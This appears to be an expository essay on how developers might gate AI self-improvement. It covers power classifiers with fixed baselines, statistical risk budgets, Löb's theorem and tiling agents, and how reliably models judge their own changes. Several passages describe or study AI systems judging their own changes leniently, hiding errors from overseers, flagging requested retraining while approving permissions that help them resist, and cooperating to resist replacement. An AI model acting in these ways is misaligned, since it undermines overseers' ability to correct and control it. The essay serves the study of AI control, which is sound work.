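Suppose a classifier flags any change that makes a system at least 50% more productive than the version before it. Arbital's *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, an essay by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, gives the example of ten software improvements of 30% each. The classifier would flag none of them, but together they make the system about 13.8 times as productive (1.3¹⁰).

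Christiano used the example to discuss a different question, whether an AI would keep its goals as it modified itself. He argued that talk of "billions" of changes is misleading, because after tens of them the system has far outgrown its original design. If he is right, people could review every important change, but a 30% improvement may consist of hundreds of small edits that reach the gate one at a time.

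The classifier can catch the series by comparing each candidate with a fixed baseline instead of the previous version. The second improvement takes the system to 1.3², or 1.69, times the baseline, so the classifier flags it. From then on it would flag every candidate, including harmless ones, so the developer has to reset the baseline to the current system whenever a reviewer approves it. In this series the reviewer would look at every second improvement, five in all. The system could still become 13.8 times as productive, but it could never gain more than 50% without a review. The reviewer has to judge the whole system, because someone who looks only at the latest 30% improvement would miss the cumulative gain.

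Fixed baselines matter even more for gains too small to measure. Few benchmarks can detect an improvement of 0.5%, but a thousand of them compound to a factor of about 147. Compared with a fixed baseline, the system crosses the 50% threshold at the 82nd change.

Reviewing changes in batches also helps. Christiano estimates that waiting to install a package of changes until it would make the system 30% faster slows the work by less than 25%. In the meantime the old system works at speed 1, when the updated one would have worked at 1.3 at most, so the work runs at no less than 1/1.3, or about 77%, of the speed it could have had.

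Medical software has a similar problem with quality. If a regulator approves any update that is at most slightly worse than the last approved version, quality can decline a little with each update, which is known as bio-creep. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019), by Jean Feng, Scott Emerson and Noah Simon, compares approval policies in simulations. Bio-creep occurred regularly under policies that did not guarantee an error rate. Policies that controlled the error rate limited bio-creep and still approved most of the useful updates. Small increases in power accumulate in the same way if a power classifier allows each one.

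### Changes that matter only together

Suppose one change lets the coding agent save files in a shared folder, and a later change adds a nightly job that runs every script in that folder. With only the first change, the agent's files are stored but not run, and with only the second, the job runs only scripts that engineers wrote. Together, the changes let the agent start programs at night that nobody has read.

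A set of n changes has 2ⁿ subsets, so 20 changes have about a million and 50 have about 10¹⁵, which is too many to test. Fifty changes have only 1,225 pairs, so testing every pair is manageable, but it misses any effect that needs three or more changes at once.

A developer usually doesn't have to test every subset of changes, because only one combination is running at any time. After each change, the classifier can compare the complete new system with the baseline, which takes 50 comparisons for 50 changes. These comparisons also cover cases where the agent uses only some of its tools. An agent with 50 tools can ignore 48 of them, so the best it can do with all 50 is at least as good as the best it can do with any two. But removing a change produces a new combination, which needs its own comparison.

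Judging the complete system is hard. A classifier that reads only the proposed edit cannot connect the nightly job with a permission that the agent got months ago. Considering the whole system requires a detailed model of it, which makes the classifier hard to inspect.

The same problem appears in the mathematics of learning. In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) measure the capacity of a family of yes-or-no rules by its VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the family can label in every possible way. A family with only one rule has VC dimension 0, because it can label each input in only one way. But three inputs have eight possible labellings, and eight single-rule families, one for each labelling, together form a family with VC dimension 3. Wang and colleagues therefore point out that limiting the capacity of each version a system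 might become does not limit the capacity of all the versions taken together.

### A score that falls as the system gets better

A fixed baseline helps only if the score measures the right thing. Moser and colleagues show how a time limit can mislead a gate over a series of changes, with no self-reference and no adversary. In their construction, a benchmark gives a program a fixed time for each task. The measured score counts the tasks it solves within the limit, and the true score counts all the tasks it eventually solves. With ten tasks, the versions are as follows:

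| Version | Solves at once | Solves after the limit | Gets wrong | Measured score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p₀ | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| p₁ | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| p₂ | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| p₃ | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| p₄ | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| p₅ | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Moser and colleagues read the table from top to bottom as a series of five updates. Each update replaces two slow successes with one fast success and one failure. A gate that approves any update that raises the measured score accepts all five. The measured score rises from 0 to 5 while the true score falls from 10 to 5.

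For a power classifier, the dangerous series of changes runs from p₅ to p₀. The true score rises from 5 to 10 while the measured score falls from 5 to 0, so the classifier clears five increases in a row. Comparing p₀ directly with the original p₅ doesn't help, because that comparison uses the same time limit as the step-by-step ones.

Moser and colleagues propose keeping the short test for each change and occasionally re-evaluating the system with a longer time limit. Once the limit exceeds the delay, the slow successes count and the evaluation detects the increase. They leave open how fast the gap can grow if the proposer adapts to the schedule. The longest evaluation should run for as long as the system can run in actual use, to catch programs that simply wait longer. It should also allow more attempts and better tools than the routine test, which may miss increases that appear only under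 those conditions.

### How errors add up

A classifier that misses 1% of power increases, independently each time, will almost certainly miss at least one if a system proposes a thousand of them. Christiano notes that the failures of related changes are highly correlated, which would make the chance of at least one failure grow more slowly. But if failures are correlated, a classifier that misses one increase will probably miss others like it.

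The developer can make the classifier stricter over time. Suppose it would miss an increase in power with probability 1/4 at the first step, 1/9 at the second, 1/16 at the third, and so on. Even if every proposal in an endless sequence were an increase, the chance that the classifier never missed one would be exactly 1/2. Scrivens asks how such a schedule affects the changes that the classifier should approve.

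As before, let δ be the share of increases that the classifier misses and h the share of harmless changes that it clears, now with a subscript for the step. Scrivens sets two conditions for endless safe self-improvement:

- The sum of all the δₙ is finite, so the total risk has a limit.
- The sum of all the hₙ is infinite, so the system never stops accepting good changes.

The two conflict because of the inequality

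hₙ ≤ C × δₙ^β,

where C is a constant and β lies between 0 and 1. To see why it holds, take the set of measurements for which the classifier clears a change. Increases fall into this set with probability δ and harmless changes with probability h. If the two groups overlap, harmless changes can outnumber increases by a huge factor only in rare cases. A set that contains almost no increases therefore contains few harmless changes as well. Hölder's inequality, a standard bound on the average of a product, makes this precise.

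For two bell curves whose centres are one standard deviation apart, one version of the bound is h ≤ e × δ^(2/3), where e is about 2.718. If δ follows the schedule 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, hₙ is at most e/(n + 1)^(4/3), and these terms add up to about 7. Even if the proposer sent harmless changes forever, the classifier would approve at most about seven of them on average.

This argument works for any δₙ that falls at least as fast as 1/nᵖ, for some p above 1. It doesn't work for 1/(n ln² n), which also has a finite sum but falls more slowly. Scrivens concedes that the best classifier could then meet both conditions in principle. With bell curves, it does meet them, because the total of the hₙ grows without limit, though more and more slowly. So the theorem rules out a family of schedules, but it doesn't show that classifiers cannot support endless self-improvement.

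### Eighty-seven changes in a million

For a series of fixed length, Scrivens calculates the most that a classifier can clear. If there are N proposals and the δₙ may add up to B, the best plan is to spread the budget evenly, which gives a ceiling of

N × Φ(Φ⁻¹(B/N) + Δ).

The paper's headline figure uses a million proposals, a budget of 1 and a separation Δ of 1. This is the earlier case of one miss in a million, in which the classifier clears about 8.72 harmless changes in 100,000, or 87 in a million, so the paper's arithmetic is right. With the same budget and separation, the ceiling is 9 changes out of 100, 18 out of 1,000 and 33 out of 10,000.

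But the calculation makes inconsistent assumptions about the proposals. The figure of 87 changes assumes that all million are harmless, while the budget of one miss assumes that all million increase power. Suppose instead that 2% increase power and that the developer will accept one missed increase on average. The classifier is then allowed to miss one increase in 20,000, and it can clear about 1,900 of the 980,000 harmless changes, which is still only 0.2%.

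The separation Δ matters far more. If Δ is 3, the ceiling rises from 87 to about 40,000, and if Δ is 5, it rises to about 597,000. Scrivens contrasts the 87 changes with about 500,000 for a verifier, a gate that accepts a change only when it can prove the change safe. The 500,000 figure applies if the verifier can prove half of all proposals safe. A classifier with a separation of 5 would have a higher ceiling than that.

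### What the verifier knew

*Empirical Validation of the Classification-Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* tests the theory on a neural network with 240 parameters that steers a simulated robot past three round obstacles. The network counts as unsafe if the robot enters an obstacle. Each proposed change adds random noise to the parameters, and only about 19% of changes to a safe network leave it safe.

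Scrivens tested eighteen classifiers. One small network, trained once, approved 37% of unsafe changes and 42% of safe ones over 500 rounds. Another, retrained during the run, soon rejected everything. A deep network labelled all 1,000 of its training examples correctly, but on new changes its δₙ added up to 52 and its hₙ to 66, so it could hardly tell safe changes from unsafe ones.

All eighteen failed, but almost any classifier would fail this standard. A classifier that keeps the same threshold and misses any fixed share of unsafe changes has infinite total risk over an endless series. In a separate experiment with artificial data and a separation of 2, the best classifier also failed the standard, missing 18.5% of unsafe changes and clearing 86.4% of safe ones.

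The verifier in these experiments measures only how far the new parameters are from those of a network that has passed the safety test. It accepts a change if the distance is below m/L, the limit described earlier, which was about 0.0073 for this robot. It accepted all 500 changes it was tested on, and all of them were safe, so a gate that accepted everything would have done just as well. Those changes were also about thirty times smaller than the ones the classifiers were tested on. The verifier would have accepted fewer than one in a million changes of that larger size.

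Scrivens concludes that gates should rely on verification rather than classification. Yet the verifier also takes a change and returns yes or no, so it is a classifier in the ordinary sense. The theorem does not apply to it because the theorem assumes overlap, meaning that unsafe changes occur wherever safe ones do. Within the verifier's radius, every change is safe, provided that m and L are right. Any classifier that received the distance as one of its measurements could use the same cut-off.

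The verifier's advantage therefore comes from having m and L, which the classifiers lacked. Scrivens found these values by running the safe network in 100 scenarios and testing about 300 altered copies. Access to the parameters was not enough, since at least twelve of the eighteen classifiers received all 240 of them and still failed. The classifiers could not have learned the safe radius from their examples either, because a typical training change was about 21 times too large to fall within it. A proved value of L makes the verifier's result certain for every change within the radius, which examples cannot do, while an estimated value provides only good evidence.

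Small steps soon reach the edge of the permitted region, so Scrivens moves the region's centre. After each batch of changes, the best version so far goes through the full safety test and becomes the centre of a new region. The boundary between safe and unsafe stays fixed even though the baseline moves. Over ten such moves, the robot's margin from the obstacles shrank from 0.357 to 0.050, and the permitted changes shrank with it, so the margin worked like a running total. A power gate would need a fixed boundary too. If the limit were "50% more powerful than the current version", the moves would compound as in Christiano's example.

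Moving the centre also made errors possible. In one of five runs with a simulated arm, the gate accepted 6 unsafe changes in 400 checks. Scrivens then used the method on 200 training steps of Qwen2.5-7B, a language model. The gate accepted 158 steps on distance alone. At the other 42, it tested the model on ten prompts, and the model passed every time. The parameters ended 234 times the permitted radius from their starting point. In a second run with 50 prompts, the model failed 20 of 49 tests and did not meet the safety standard at the end.

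Both of Scrivens's papers are single-author preprints. In the experiments, "unsafe" means that a robot hits an obstacle, a score falls below a threshold or a model fails test prompts. None of the experiments measures whether a change increases power.

### Spending a risk budget

Statisticians can limit the total risk of error across a series of changes without giving up on later ones. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the Gödel machine's proofs with statistical tests and sets one limit on the probability of error for the whole series. If that limit is 5%, the k-th test may go wrong with probability at most 0.05/(k(k + 1)), which is 2.5% for the first test, 0.83% for the second and about 0.045% for the tenth.

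These probabilities add up to at most 5%, no matter how many tests there are. The chance of at least one error is never greater than their sum, so it is also at most 5%, even if the errors aren't independent. But the system must freeze each candidate before it collects the data for that test, and a failed attempt uses up its share of the 5% like any other.

Wu and colleagues guard against accepting a change that is not an improvement. A power gate would reverse the test. It would start from the assumption that the candidate scores at least, say, 10 percentage points above a fixed baseline, and clear the change only if the data contradict this strongly enough. The chance of ever clearing a version that far above the baseline would then be at most 5%, as long as the score reflects power. No statistical test can show that an increase is exactly zero, so the gate has to allow some increase. Measuring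 this allowance from a fixed baseline stops it from growing with each change.

Later tests need more data because they are stricter, but the amount grows slowly. Suppose a harmless change leaves the score at the baseline, and the developer wants the gate to have a 90% probability of clearing such a change at each test. A formula adapted from Wu and colleagues gives about 2,400 paired comparisons of the two versions for the first test, 6,300 for the thousandth and 9,900 for the millionth, which is about four times as many as for the first.

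Scrivens's ceiling arises because a fixed separation provides equally weak evidence for every change, however strict the classifier has become. Wu and colleagues prove a similar limit for their own method. If the strength of the evidence in each test has a fixed upper bound, the expected number of acceptances over an endless series is finite. More evidence for each change can lift the limit. For a power classifier, that evidence would come from longer evaluations or a better model of the system.

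The experiments by Wu and colleagues support careful testing more clearly than they do the lifetime budget. In one, repeated 2,000 times, a program adjusts its settings for numerical integration over 40 rounds. With quick checks on eight samples, 76.5% of runs accepted at least one change that was not an improvement. With the budget, no runs did, but they needed 8.9 times as many evaluations. An ordinary 5% test on each change also made no errors and needed slightly fewer evaluations than the budget.

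On artificial data, the budget reduced the share of runs with an error from 3–4% to about 0.2%. Nearly all the errors it prevented involved changes with no effect. It also reduced the number of useful changes accepted. With at most 512 observations per test, the chance of accepting one particular small improvement was 28.7% at the ordinary 5% level and only 4.6% at the level used for the tenth test. A power gate with a similar cap on data would send more and more harmless changes to people as the series went on.

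A developer who is tired of the growing queue may want to start a new budget, but then the 5% no longer covers the whole series. The proposer can also waste the budget on pointless changes, though this only makes the gate stricter. A more serious weakness is that the data may change over time. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), a follow-up to the research on bio-creep, points out that earlier guarantees like this one hold only if the data come from the same distribution throughout. A coding agent that gets better will probably receive harder bugs. Wu and colleagues describe a successor from July 2026, Biswa Sengupta's SEA, which reuses their budget in a broader agent design. Sengupta does not prove that the combination is safe when the system's own changes shift the distribution.

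### A cap on everything the system can become

Another way to stop errors from accumulating is to set a limit that covers every later version at once. Wang and colleagues developed such a limit for systems that change how they learn. Suppose a system separates two groups of data points with a curve, and may make the curve more flexible whenever this improves the fit. Eventually the curve can fit any pattern, including pure noise, so a good fit is no longer evidence that it will separate new points correctly. Wang and colleagues call this conflict between improving the fit and learning reliably the utility–learning tension. They prove that the system can learn reliably from a limited amount of data, whatever the data's distribution, exactly when the set of all rules it could ever reach has a finite VC dimension.

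Under their remedy, the gate accepts a change only if it lowers the error on separate validation data by a set margin and the new version belongs to a family of limited capacity that people chose beforehand. The margin allows for measurement error in every member of the family at once, so the chance of a wrong acceptance doesn't grow with the number of changes, and the gate can reuse the same validation data. The number of accepted changes is also limited. If the system starts with an error of 30%, the best member of the family has an error of 10%, and each change must cut the true error by at least one percentage point, the gate can accept at most 20 changes.

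*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) applies the result to safety training. Human feedback, written principles and adversarial tests all give a system a finite number of corrections to generalise from. If its capacity grows without limit, the corrections may stop generalising. A system that benefits from extra capacity also has an incentive to loosen the cap, so Wang and colleagues want the gate to be unchangeable, enforced from outside, or changeable only in ways that preserve the same cap. They don't claim to have solved the problem of how to protect the gate.

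Capacity in this sense differs from power, because a model can become much better at its work by training on better data with no change in its VC dimension. But a developer can use the same idea by setting fixed limits on the coding agent's total computing, spending, running processes and permissions, and asking people to review the most that any system could do within those limits. If the limits hold, no later sequence of changes can exceed them, however long it is. This works much better for resources and permissions than for skill, because nobody knows how capable the best program would be with a given amount of computing.

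## Whether a system can judge its own changes

An AI system can gather the detailed knowledge needed to judge whether a change increases its skill, but there are reasons to doubt its verdict. The coding agent can read its own scaffold, search its logs for bugs it nearly fixed, and run trials on a copy of itself. If its verdicts were reliable, it could clear its own harmless changes and send only the rest to a person. However, an agent that acts on proofs cannot prove that its own proofs are trustworthy, no agent can foresee in detail what a more capable version of itself would do, and a system that benefits from a change has a reason to judge it leniently.

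### Löb's theorem

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) studies "tiling" agents, which approve the construction of agents very like themselves, goals included, so that the pattern repeats from one generation to the next. The paper considers an agent that takes an action only when it has proved that the action is safe. It shows that such an agent runs into a logical obstacle if it tries to approve a successor with the same rule and axioms by arguing that the two reason alike and that its own reasoning is sound.

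The obstacle comes from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955. Let T be a system of axioms and rules that can describe its own proofs, as ordinary arithmetic can, and let □φ mean "T proves φ". The statement □φ → φ means that if T proves φ, then φ is true. Löb showed that if T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ. So T can prove this implication only for statements that it can also prove outright.

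The proof uses a sentence ψ that T can prove equivalent to □ψ → φ. In words, ψ is "if T proves this sentence, then φ", and it can refer to itself for the same reason that a program can contain its own text. Assume that T proves □φ → φ.

1. If T proves ψ, then T proves □ψ → φ, because the two are equivalent.
2. If T proves ψ, then T also proves □ψ, because it can check the proof.
3. Together, these mean that if T proves ψ, then T proves φ. T can carry out this argument itself, so it proves □ψ → □φ.
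4. By assumption, T proves □φ → φ, so it proves □ψ → φ.
5. That statement is equivalent to ψ. So T proves ψ, and therefore □ψ, and therefore, by step 4, φ.

If φ is the false statement 0 = 1, then □φ → φ means that T never proves 0 = 1, i.e. that T is consistent. A system that proved its own consistency would therefore also prove 0 = 1. This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) derives the same obstacle from it.

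Let P be the current agent and Q its successor, and write S(b) for "action b is safe". In a power gate, each action would install a further change, and the action would be safe if that change did not increase power. Q takes an action only after proving in T that the action is safe. P installs Q only after proving in T that everything Q does will be safe.

1. P can read Q's code and prove that if Q takes action b, then T proves S(b).
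2. To conclude that b is safe, P needs the statement □S(b) → S(b).
3. By Löb's theorem, T proves that statement only if T proves S(b).

P can therefore use this argument only for actions that it could have proved safe itself, one at a time, but the better successor was meant to find actions that P would not have found. Using a system that asserts its own trustworthiness for every b would not solve this problem, because by Löb's theorem such a system would prove every action safe, including disastrous ones.

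This problem is separate from the problem of harmless changes that have no proof. Even if Q has a valid proof for everything it does, P cannot approve Q by trusting the rules they share.

Löb's theorem is less of an obstacle to a test of power than to a general test of safety, because a power classifier compares two versions. Suppose the agent tidies the code of its proof checker. T may well be able to prove that the new checker accepts exactly the same proofs as the old one, since that claim is about two programs and doesn't depend on whether the proofs are right. The new version would then approve the same changes as the old one, so the rewrite adds no power. The theorem becomes an obstacle when the agent tries to prove an absolute claim, such as that no later version will ever exceed a fixed limit.

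### Repairs and what they cost

One repair gives each agent a stronger proof system than its successor. Let T₁ be T plus the assumption that whatever T proves is true. An agent that uses T₁ can approve a successor that uses T, because the assumption is about T and not T₁. An agent that uses T₂, which adds the same assumption about T₁, can approve one that uses T₁, and so on. An agent that starts with T₁₀₀ can therefore have 100 generations of successors. But each generation accepts fewer proofs than the one before, although it is supposed to be an improvement, and the last cannot approve any successor that reasons as it does.

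A developer can avoid this descent by keeping the checker outside the system. People decide that T is sound, and the same checker then examines each change that any version proposes, so no version has to prove anything about the next one's judgement. However, the system can never replace the checker, and a successor must always submit its proofs to the checker before acting on them.

Limits on time and memory do not remove the obstacle, since a version of Löb's theorem also holds for reasoners with bounded resources. Probabilistic reasoning may help more, although Soares and Fallenstein reported that many of the difficulties carry over to early attempts to combine logic with probability. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) build on Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, and sketch proofs that some probabilistic agents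 do tile.

Demski and colleagues model an agent's policy as a table that gives an action for every possible observation. A self-modifying action overwrites entries in the table. One version of an agent trusts another if it would not prefer to overwrite the other's entries, given the chance. The simplest result concerns an agent that chooses its whole table at once to maximise expected utility. They assume that utility depends only on the agent's outward behaviour, so for any table that includes a self-modification, there is an equally good one that behaves identically without it. The agent therefore never strictly prefers to modify itself. They find this unsatisfying, because an agent that has worked out all its actions in advance has no later decisions to trust.

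A more realistic agent chooses each action when the time comes, but it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it has to choose between a red and a green button twice, and somebody erases its memory of the first choice before the second. It gets $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for choosing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it is 80% sure that its other choice is red, then red is worth $4 on average and green only $2, so it chooses red. It would do better to rewrite itself to choose green both times.

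Demski and colleagues rule out such cases by assumption. They concede that the agent's trust in itself then rests on a "bold and unjustifiable assumption that it believes its own decisions are good". They next try narrower assumptions, for example that each self-modification overwrites only one entry.

These theorems concern whether an agent would want to change its decisions, which matters if one of those decisions is to leave a safeguard in place. They have little bearing on power. The agents in them already choose the best action by their own beliefs, so no self-modification can make them better at planning. Turner and colleagues' POWER has the same limit. An agent could also satisfy every assumption of the theorems and still gain resources, for example by accepting a thousand dollars of cloud credit.

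### Judging a more capable successor

An agent that fully trusted its own reasoning would still have trouble judging a successor more intelligent than itself. If it could work out what the successor would do in every situation, it could already do the same, and the successor would not be more intelligent. Soares and Fallenstein call this the Vingean principle, after the writer Vernor Vinge, who stressed how hard it is for people to predict what smarter-than-human agents will do. In their example, people could verify that a military drone obeys its rules of engagement, but an artificial general has to run a whole war and can come up with strategies that nobody has thought to check.

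A system that cannot predict its successor's exact actions can still judge them more abstractly, just as a club chess player cannot predict a grandmaster's next move but can predict who will win. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report* (2015) summarises a longer study of such judgements by Fallenstein and Soares. Expected utility maximisation, the usual model of a rational agent, does not capture this kind of reasoning. Proofs can, because one proof can cover all of a successor's actions without listing them. Fallenstein and Soares think it unlikely that real agents will base their behaviour entirely on proofs, but consider proofs the best formal model of abstract reasoning available.

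The principle causes less trouble for a power classifier than one might expect, because the classifier only has to judge whether a change makes the system more powerful. The coding agent can predict that a better planner would fix more bugs without knowing which ones. If the agent cannot foresee a new version's actions because that version plans better, it has a good reason to escalate the change.

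Resources and permissions are harder to judge, because the agent may not recognise what a more capable version could do with them. Soares and Fallenstein cite an experiment in which a genetic algorithm, a program that improves designs by trial and selection, was used to design an oscillator. It turned the tracks on a circuit board into a makeshift radio that amplified signals from nearby computers. A list of possible uses for the tracks, written beforehand, would probably not have included a radio. The coding agent might likewise approve a change that gives it write access to a folder because it has no use for the folder, but a later version might find one.

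Agents also misjudge ordinary edits. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, some of the improvements the agent proposed lowered its score. An agent that wrongly expects some edits to help will probably also wrongly expect others to make no difference.

### A judge with something to gain

All of this would apply even to a system whose reward didn't depend on its verdicts. But if the coding agent's training rewards it for fixing bugs, lenient verdicts will tend to earn it more reward, because the changes it clears start working sooner. Training could then make the agent more lenient without it planning to deceive anyone.

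A flaw in an agent's judgment can also keep it from recognizing the need for a fix. Suppose an update makes the agent slightly too willing to approve changes that weaken its supervision. When someone proposes a repair, the agent evaluates it by its new standards and concludes that it is unnecessary.

Salib (2024) argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that AI systems often have an incentive not to improve themselves, because an improved successor could threaten an AI for the same reasons that highly capable AI could threaten people. A capable system can have almost any goal, and it is hard to give it exactly the intended one. Most goals also give a system reason to acquire resources and avoid being shut down. In Salib's example, an AI that makes paperclips builds a more powerful system to collect steel, and the new system starts taking apart the first one's hardware.

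Copying the goal into a successor may not help. If the first AI gets credit only for the paperclips it makes itself, a successor with a copy of that goal gets credit only for the paperclips the successor makes, and the two compete for steel. To avoid this, they would have to share a single objective, with one score stored in one place, or the first AI would have to alter its own code instead of building another system. Salib thinks most of the difficulty of alignment would remain even if the AI modified itself.

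Salib argues that whether an AI would hold back depends on the order in which it becomes able to improve itself, recognise the danger and align an improved version. An AI that could improve itself might go ahead if it did not recognise the danger, but would wait if it did and could not yet solve the alignment problem. Salib expects the second situation to be common, since roughly human intelligence is enough to see the risk but has not been enough to remove it. He therefore predicts that progress will pause around human level, "at least if AIs have their way". He also argues that AI systems could cooperate to resist improvement more easily than people can.

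His prediction is hard to test while people decide which improvements to make. METR found that models speed up work on their successors at Anthropic, but the models do this under human direction. An AI can also help build a successor without first considering whether it should.

Even if Salib is right, a system that feared a successor would judge increases in power unevenly. The danger he describes comes from a change of goals, so it gives the system reason to be strict about retraining its weights or building a separate agent, but not about a higher retry limit, a bigger budget or a new password, which increase its power without changing its goals. A system that wanted to avoid replacement might even flag harmless retraining that people had asked for, and approve permissions that would help it resist.

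### Christiano's reply

In his Arbital essay, the source of the ten 30% improvements, Christiano argues that none of this needs a special theory. He imagines an agent A that shares our values and estimates every quantity, empirical or mathematical, as well as we do. A is considering whether to create an agent B, which might be a new design or a later version of A. A can estimate how good the outcome would be if B existed, as it would any other quantity. It will not predictably overestimate or underestimate this, so it will give B's existence the right weight in its decision. Christiano concludes that researchers will probably solve the problem on the way to human-level AI, and that if they don't, they can safely leave it to such an AI.

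Christiano does not think that this agent needs to prove its own reasoning sound. People trust their own judgement to the extent that experience has shown it to be reliable, not because of an axiom. An agent could treat its own judgement as strong evidence, as it would a wise colleague's, and revise it in light of new considerations. Some researchers worry that an AI with a mistaken idea of valid reasoning would pass the mistake on to every successor. But Christiano expects an AI that wants to make accurate predictions to adopt whatever patterns of reasoning produce them, including the laws of arithmetic.

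A long series of changes may require great confidence in each one. Christiano argues that an AI with well-calibrated beliefs that shares our values will be as cautious as it should be. This caution might still slow careful developers while their competitors get ahead. But an AI that reasons as well as people can also assess and engineer reliable systems as well as they can, so he sees little value in doing this work in advance.

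He also expects ordinary testing to provide fairly high confidence. He worries most about errors that stay hidden, usually because the new system has acquired a motive to hide them. Such an error must leave the program behaving almost exactly as intended while changing what it is trying to achieve, and he thinks bugs of this kind are much easier to avoid than bugs in general. Earlier versions can watch their successors. Deciding when to deceive takes computation, which overseers could monitor. An unexpected situation is unlikely to cause bugs in several supervisory systems at once. And if a change makes a system only slightly more productive, the old version can still evaluate the new one's arguments and finished work.

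Soares and Fallenstein agree that an agent that reasoned perfectly under uncertainty would reason well about its successors. They would also delegate some of the design of later systems to early smarter-than-human ones, if people could trust those systems' work. But they hold that it is unsafe to delegate any AI problem to a highly intelligent system with an incentive to deceive its programmers.

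They also consider it risky to delegate a crucial task before people understand exactly what it is. People can ask a system for better approximations to ideal probabilistic reasoning because they know what the ideal is. Before anyone understood probability, it would have been much harder to ask for "good ways to revise how confident you are about claims". Asking a system to judge whether a change makes it more powerful is similarly vague, because people have no agreed definition of power to check its answers against.

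Christiano's reply works well against the purely logical obstacle, since few people expect real systems to act only on proofs. It is weaker against the motive to be lenient, because it assumes that the agent shares our values. Developers use a gate partly because nobody has established that the system shares them. If the system's values differ from ours, better estimates also help it find changes that reviewers will misjudge.

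Christiano also doubts that AI design involves an adversary like the ones in computer security, who search for improbable failures. But a proposer that tries many variants can find such failures by accident, even if it judges each variant without bias. A reasoner as good as the one he describes would correct for this, though only if it kept count of the variants it had tried.

### Trying a change before proving it

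Rohin Shah and Alex Zhu, two AI safety researchers, debated whether an AI needs a guarantee before it modifies itself or can make the change and see what happens. Shah thought an AI could generally manage without a formal proof if it was careful. Machine-learning systems with serious bugs often still perform fairly well. For example, OpenAI's bots for a video game at one point received a penalty for reaching level 25. A bug like this makes learning less efficient, and somebody notices and fixes it. An AI could similarly test a modified copy of itself on a set of problems and undo the change if the results were bad. Shah conceded that this would fail if the change altered the AI's behaviour drastically.

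Zhu worried about sufficiently complex changes, though he was very unsure how complex a change had to be to count. A system might judge each change to be fine, yet a policy of making every change it approved might end in disaster. He wanted some assurance from zero-shot reasoning, meaning reasoning that gets the answer right without trial and error.

Another participant in the discussion described how a system could misjudge a trial. It might accept a risky change, expecting that if the change led it astray, its future self would be disappointed and fix the problem. But the change might also alter what disappointed its future self. The participant also cited Eurisko, an early self-modifying program that sometimes disabled itself and stayed that way until its programmer noticed and restarted it. Shah replied that the objections assumed an AI much less sensible than a person, since a person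 given a tool for editing their own mind could decline to use it or study it at length first.

Soares and Fallenstein are closer to Zhu's position. They argue that with so much at stake, even extensive testing is not enough without a formal understanding of why a system should keep working outside the tests. They compare this to chess, where it would be hard to justify confidence in a practical shortcut before understanding the game as a tree of possible moves. Others have argued that such understanding will not come as proofs. Yampolskiy mentions Nivel and Thórisson's view that self-programming has to proceed by experiment because no other approach is tractable.

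How much assurance each change needs depends heavily on how many changes there will be. To have a 90% chance that none of ten changes fails badly, each can have a failure probability of about 1%, which careful testing can plausibly establish. For a billion changes, the same 90% chance requires a failure probability of about one in ten billion per change, which is far beyond what ordinary testing can establish. One defender of the research on proofs imagined a person whose mind ran on a computer and who could edit it a billion times. He argued that this person would need formally verified proofs for most of the edits, or would have to stop long before the end. Christiano expects only tens of important changes before a system outgrows its original design, so proofs are much less necessary on his view.

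A trial gives less warning about power than about bugs. The bugs Shah described produce worse results, so the system has a reason to undo them. An increase in power usually produces better results, so a system that looks only for failures will keep it. A trial on a copy can still help a power gate if somebody measures gains as well as failures and the copy cannot act outside its test environment.

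### How well language models check themselves

In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang and colleagues review several discouraging results about language models that check their own work. In 2024, Huang and colleagues found that models could not correct their own reasoning errors without outside feedback and often performed worse after revising their answers. Qu and colleagues found that same year that models often failed to correct a mistake even when they had its location. In 2025, Lu and colleagues described "metacognitive hallucinations", in which a model's flawed reflection reinforces a false belief. Self-Refine, a method in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answers, stops improving them after a few rounds.

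Much stronger models have appeared since these experiments, and they may well be better at correcting themselves. The experiments also tested whether models could find errors in answers, which is different from recognising an increase in power. But the models probably failed because they reviewed their work with the same knowledge they had used to produce it, and this problem applies to both tasks. If the coding agent proposes a change because it wrongly believes the change is harmless, it will probably still believe this when it reviews the proposal.

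Zhang and colleagues suggest that self-improvement stalls because today's models lack sufficient introspection, by which they mean the ability to simulate and evaluate their own operation. They draw on John von Neumann's idea, from the late 1940s, that machines above a critical level of complexity can build machines as complex as themselves or more so, while those below it can build only simpler ones. Zhang and colleagues propose a similar threshold for language models, which a model would cross when it could obtain and use a sufficiently complete description of whatever part of itself it was improving.

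Their program that simulates its own source code shows that complete introspection is possible in principle. They say current language models have only "quasi-introspection". The models can monitor their own work to some extent, but they have incomplete access to themselves, and their computation has limited depth and runs only from input to output.

The threshold is a hypothesis, and Zhang and colleagues mostly present it as one. Their program shows that a self-describing system can exist, but not that a language model must become one to keep improving. They acknowledge that their claim about current models is an assessment of the models' architecture and does not follow from the theorem alone. They also have no single measure of a model's complexity, so nobody can calculate how far a model is from the threshold.

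The threshold would be a poor criterion for a power gate. The Darwin Gödel Machine made its gains without access to its model's weights, so a system can become much more powerful while well below the threshold. A system above it could still misjudge its own changes, because having a program's complete code does not make the questions covered by Rice's theorem decidable.

A developer can test whether a particular system can judge its own changes. The agent could predict how each of 200 changes will affect its success rate on tests it has not seen, and a separate model could make the same predictions from the same code and logs. If the separate model does equally well, there is no reason to accept the risks of letting the agent judge itself. If the agent does better, the developer could let it add to the changes that a simpler test flags, but not remove any. Even if the agent predicts the effects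 of these 200 changes well, it might be less accurate or less honest about a change it stood to gain from.

### What an independent judge changes

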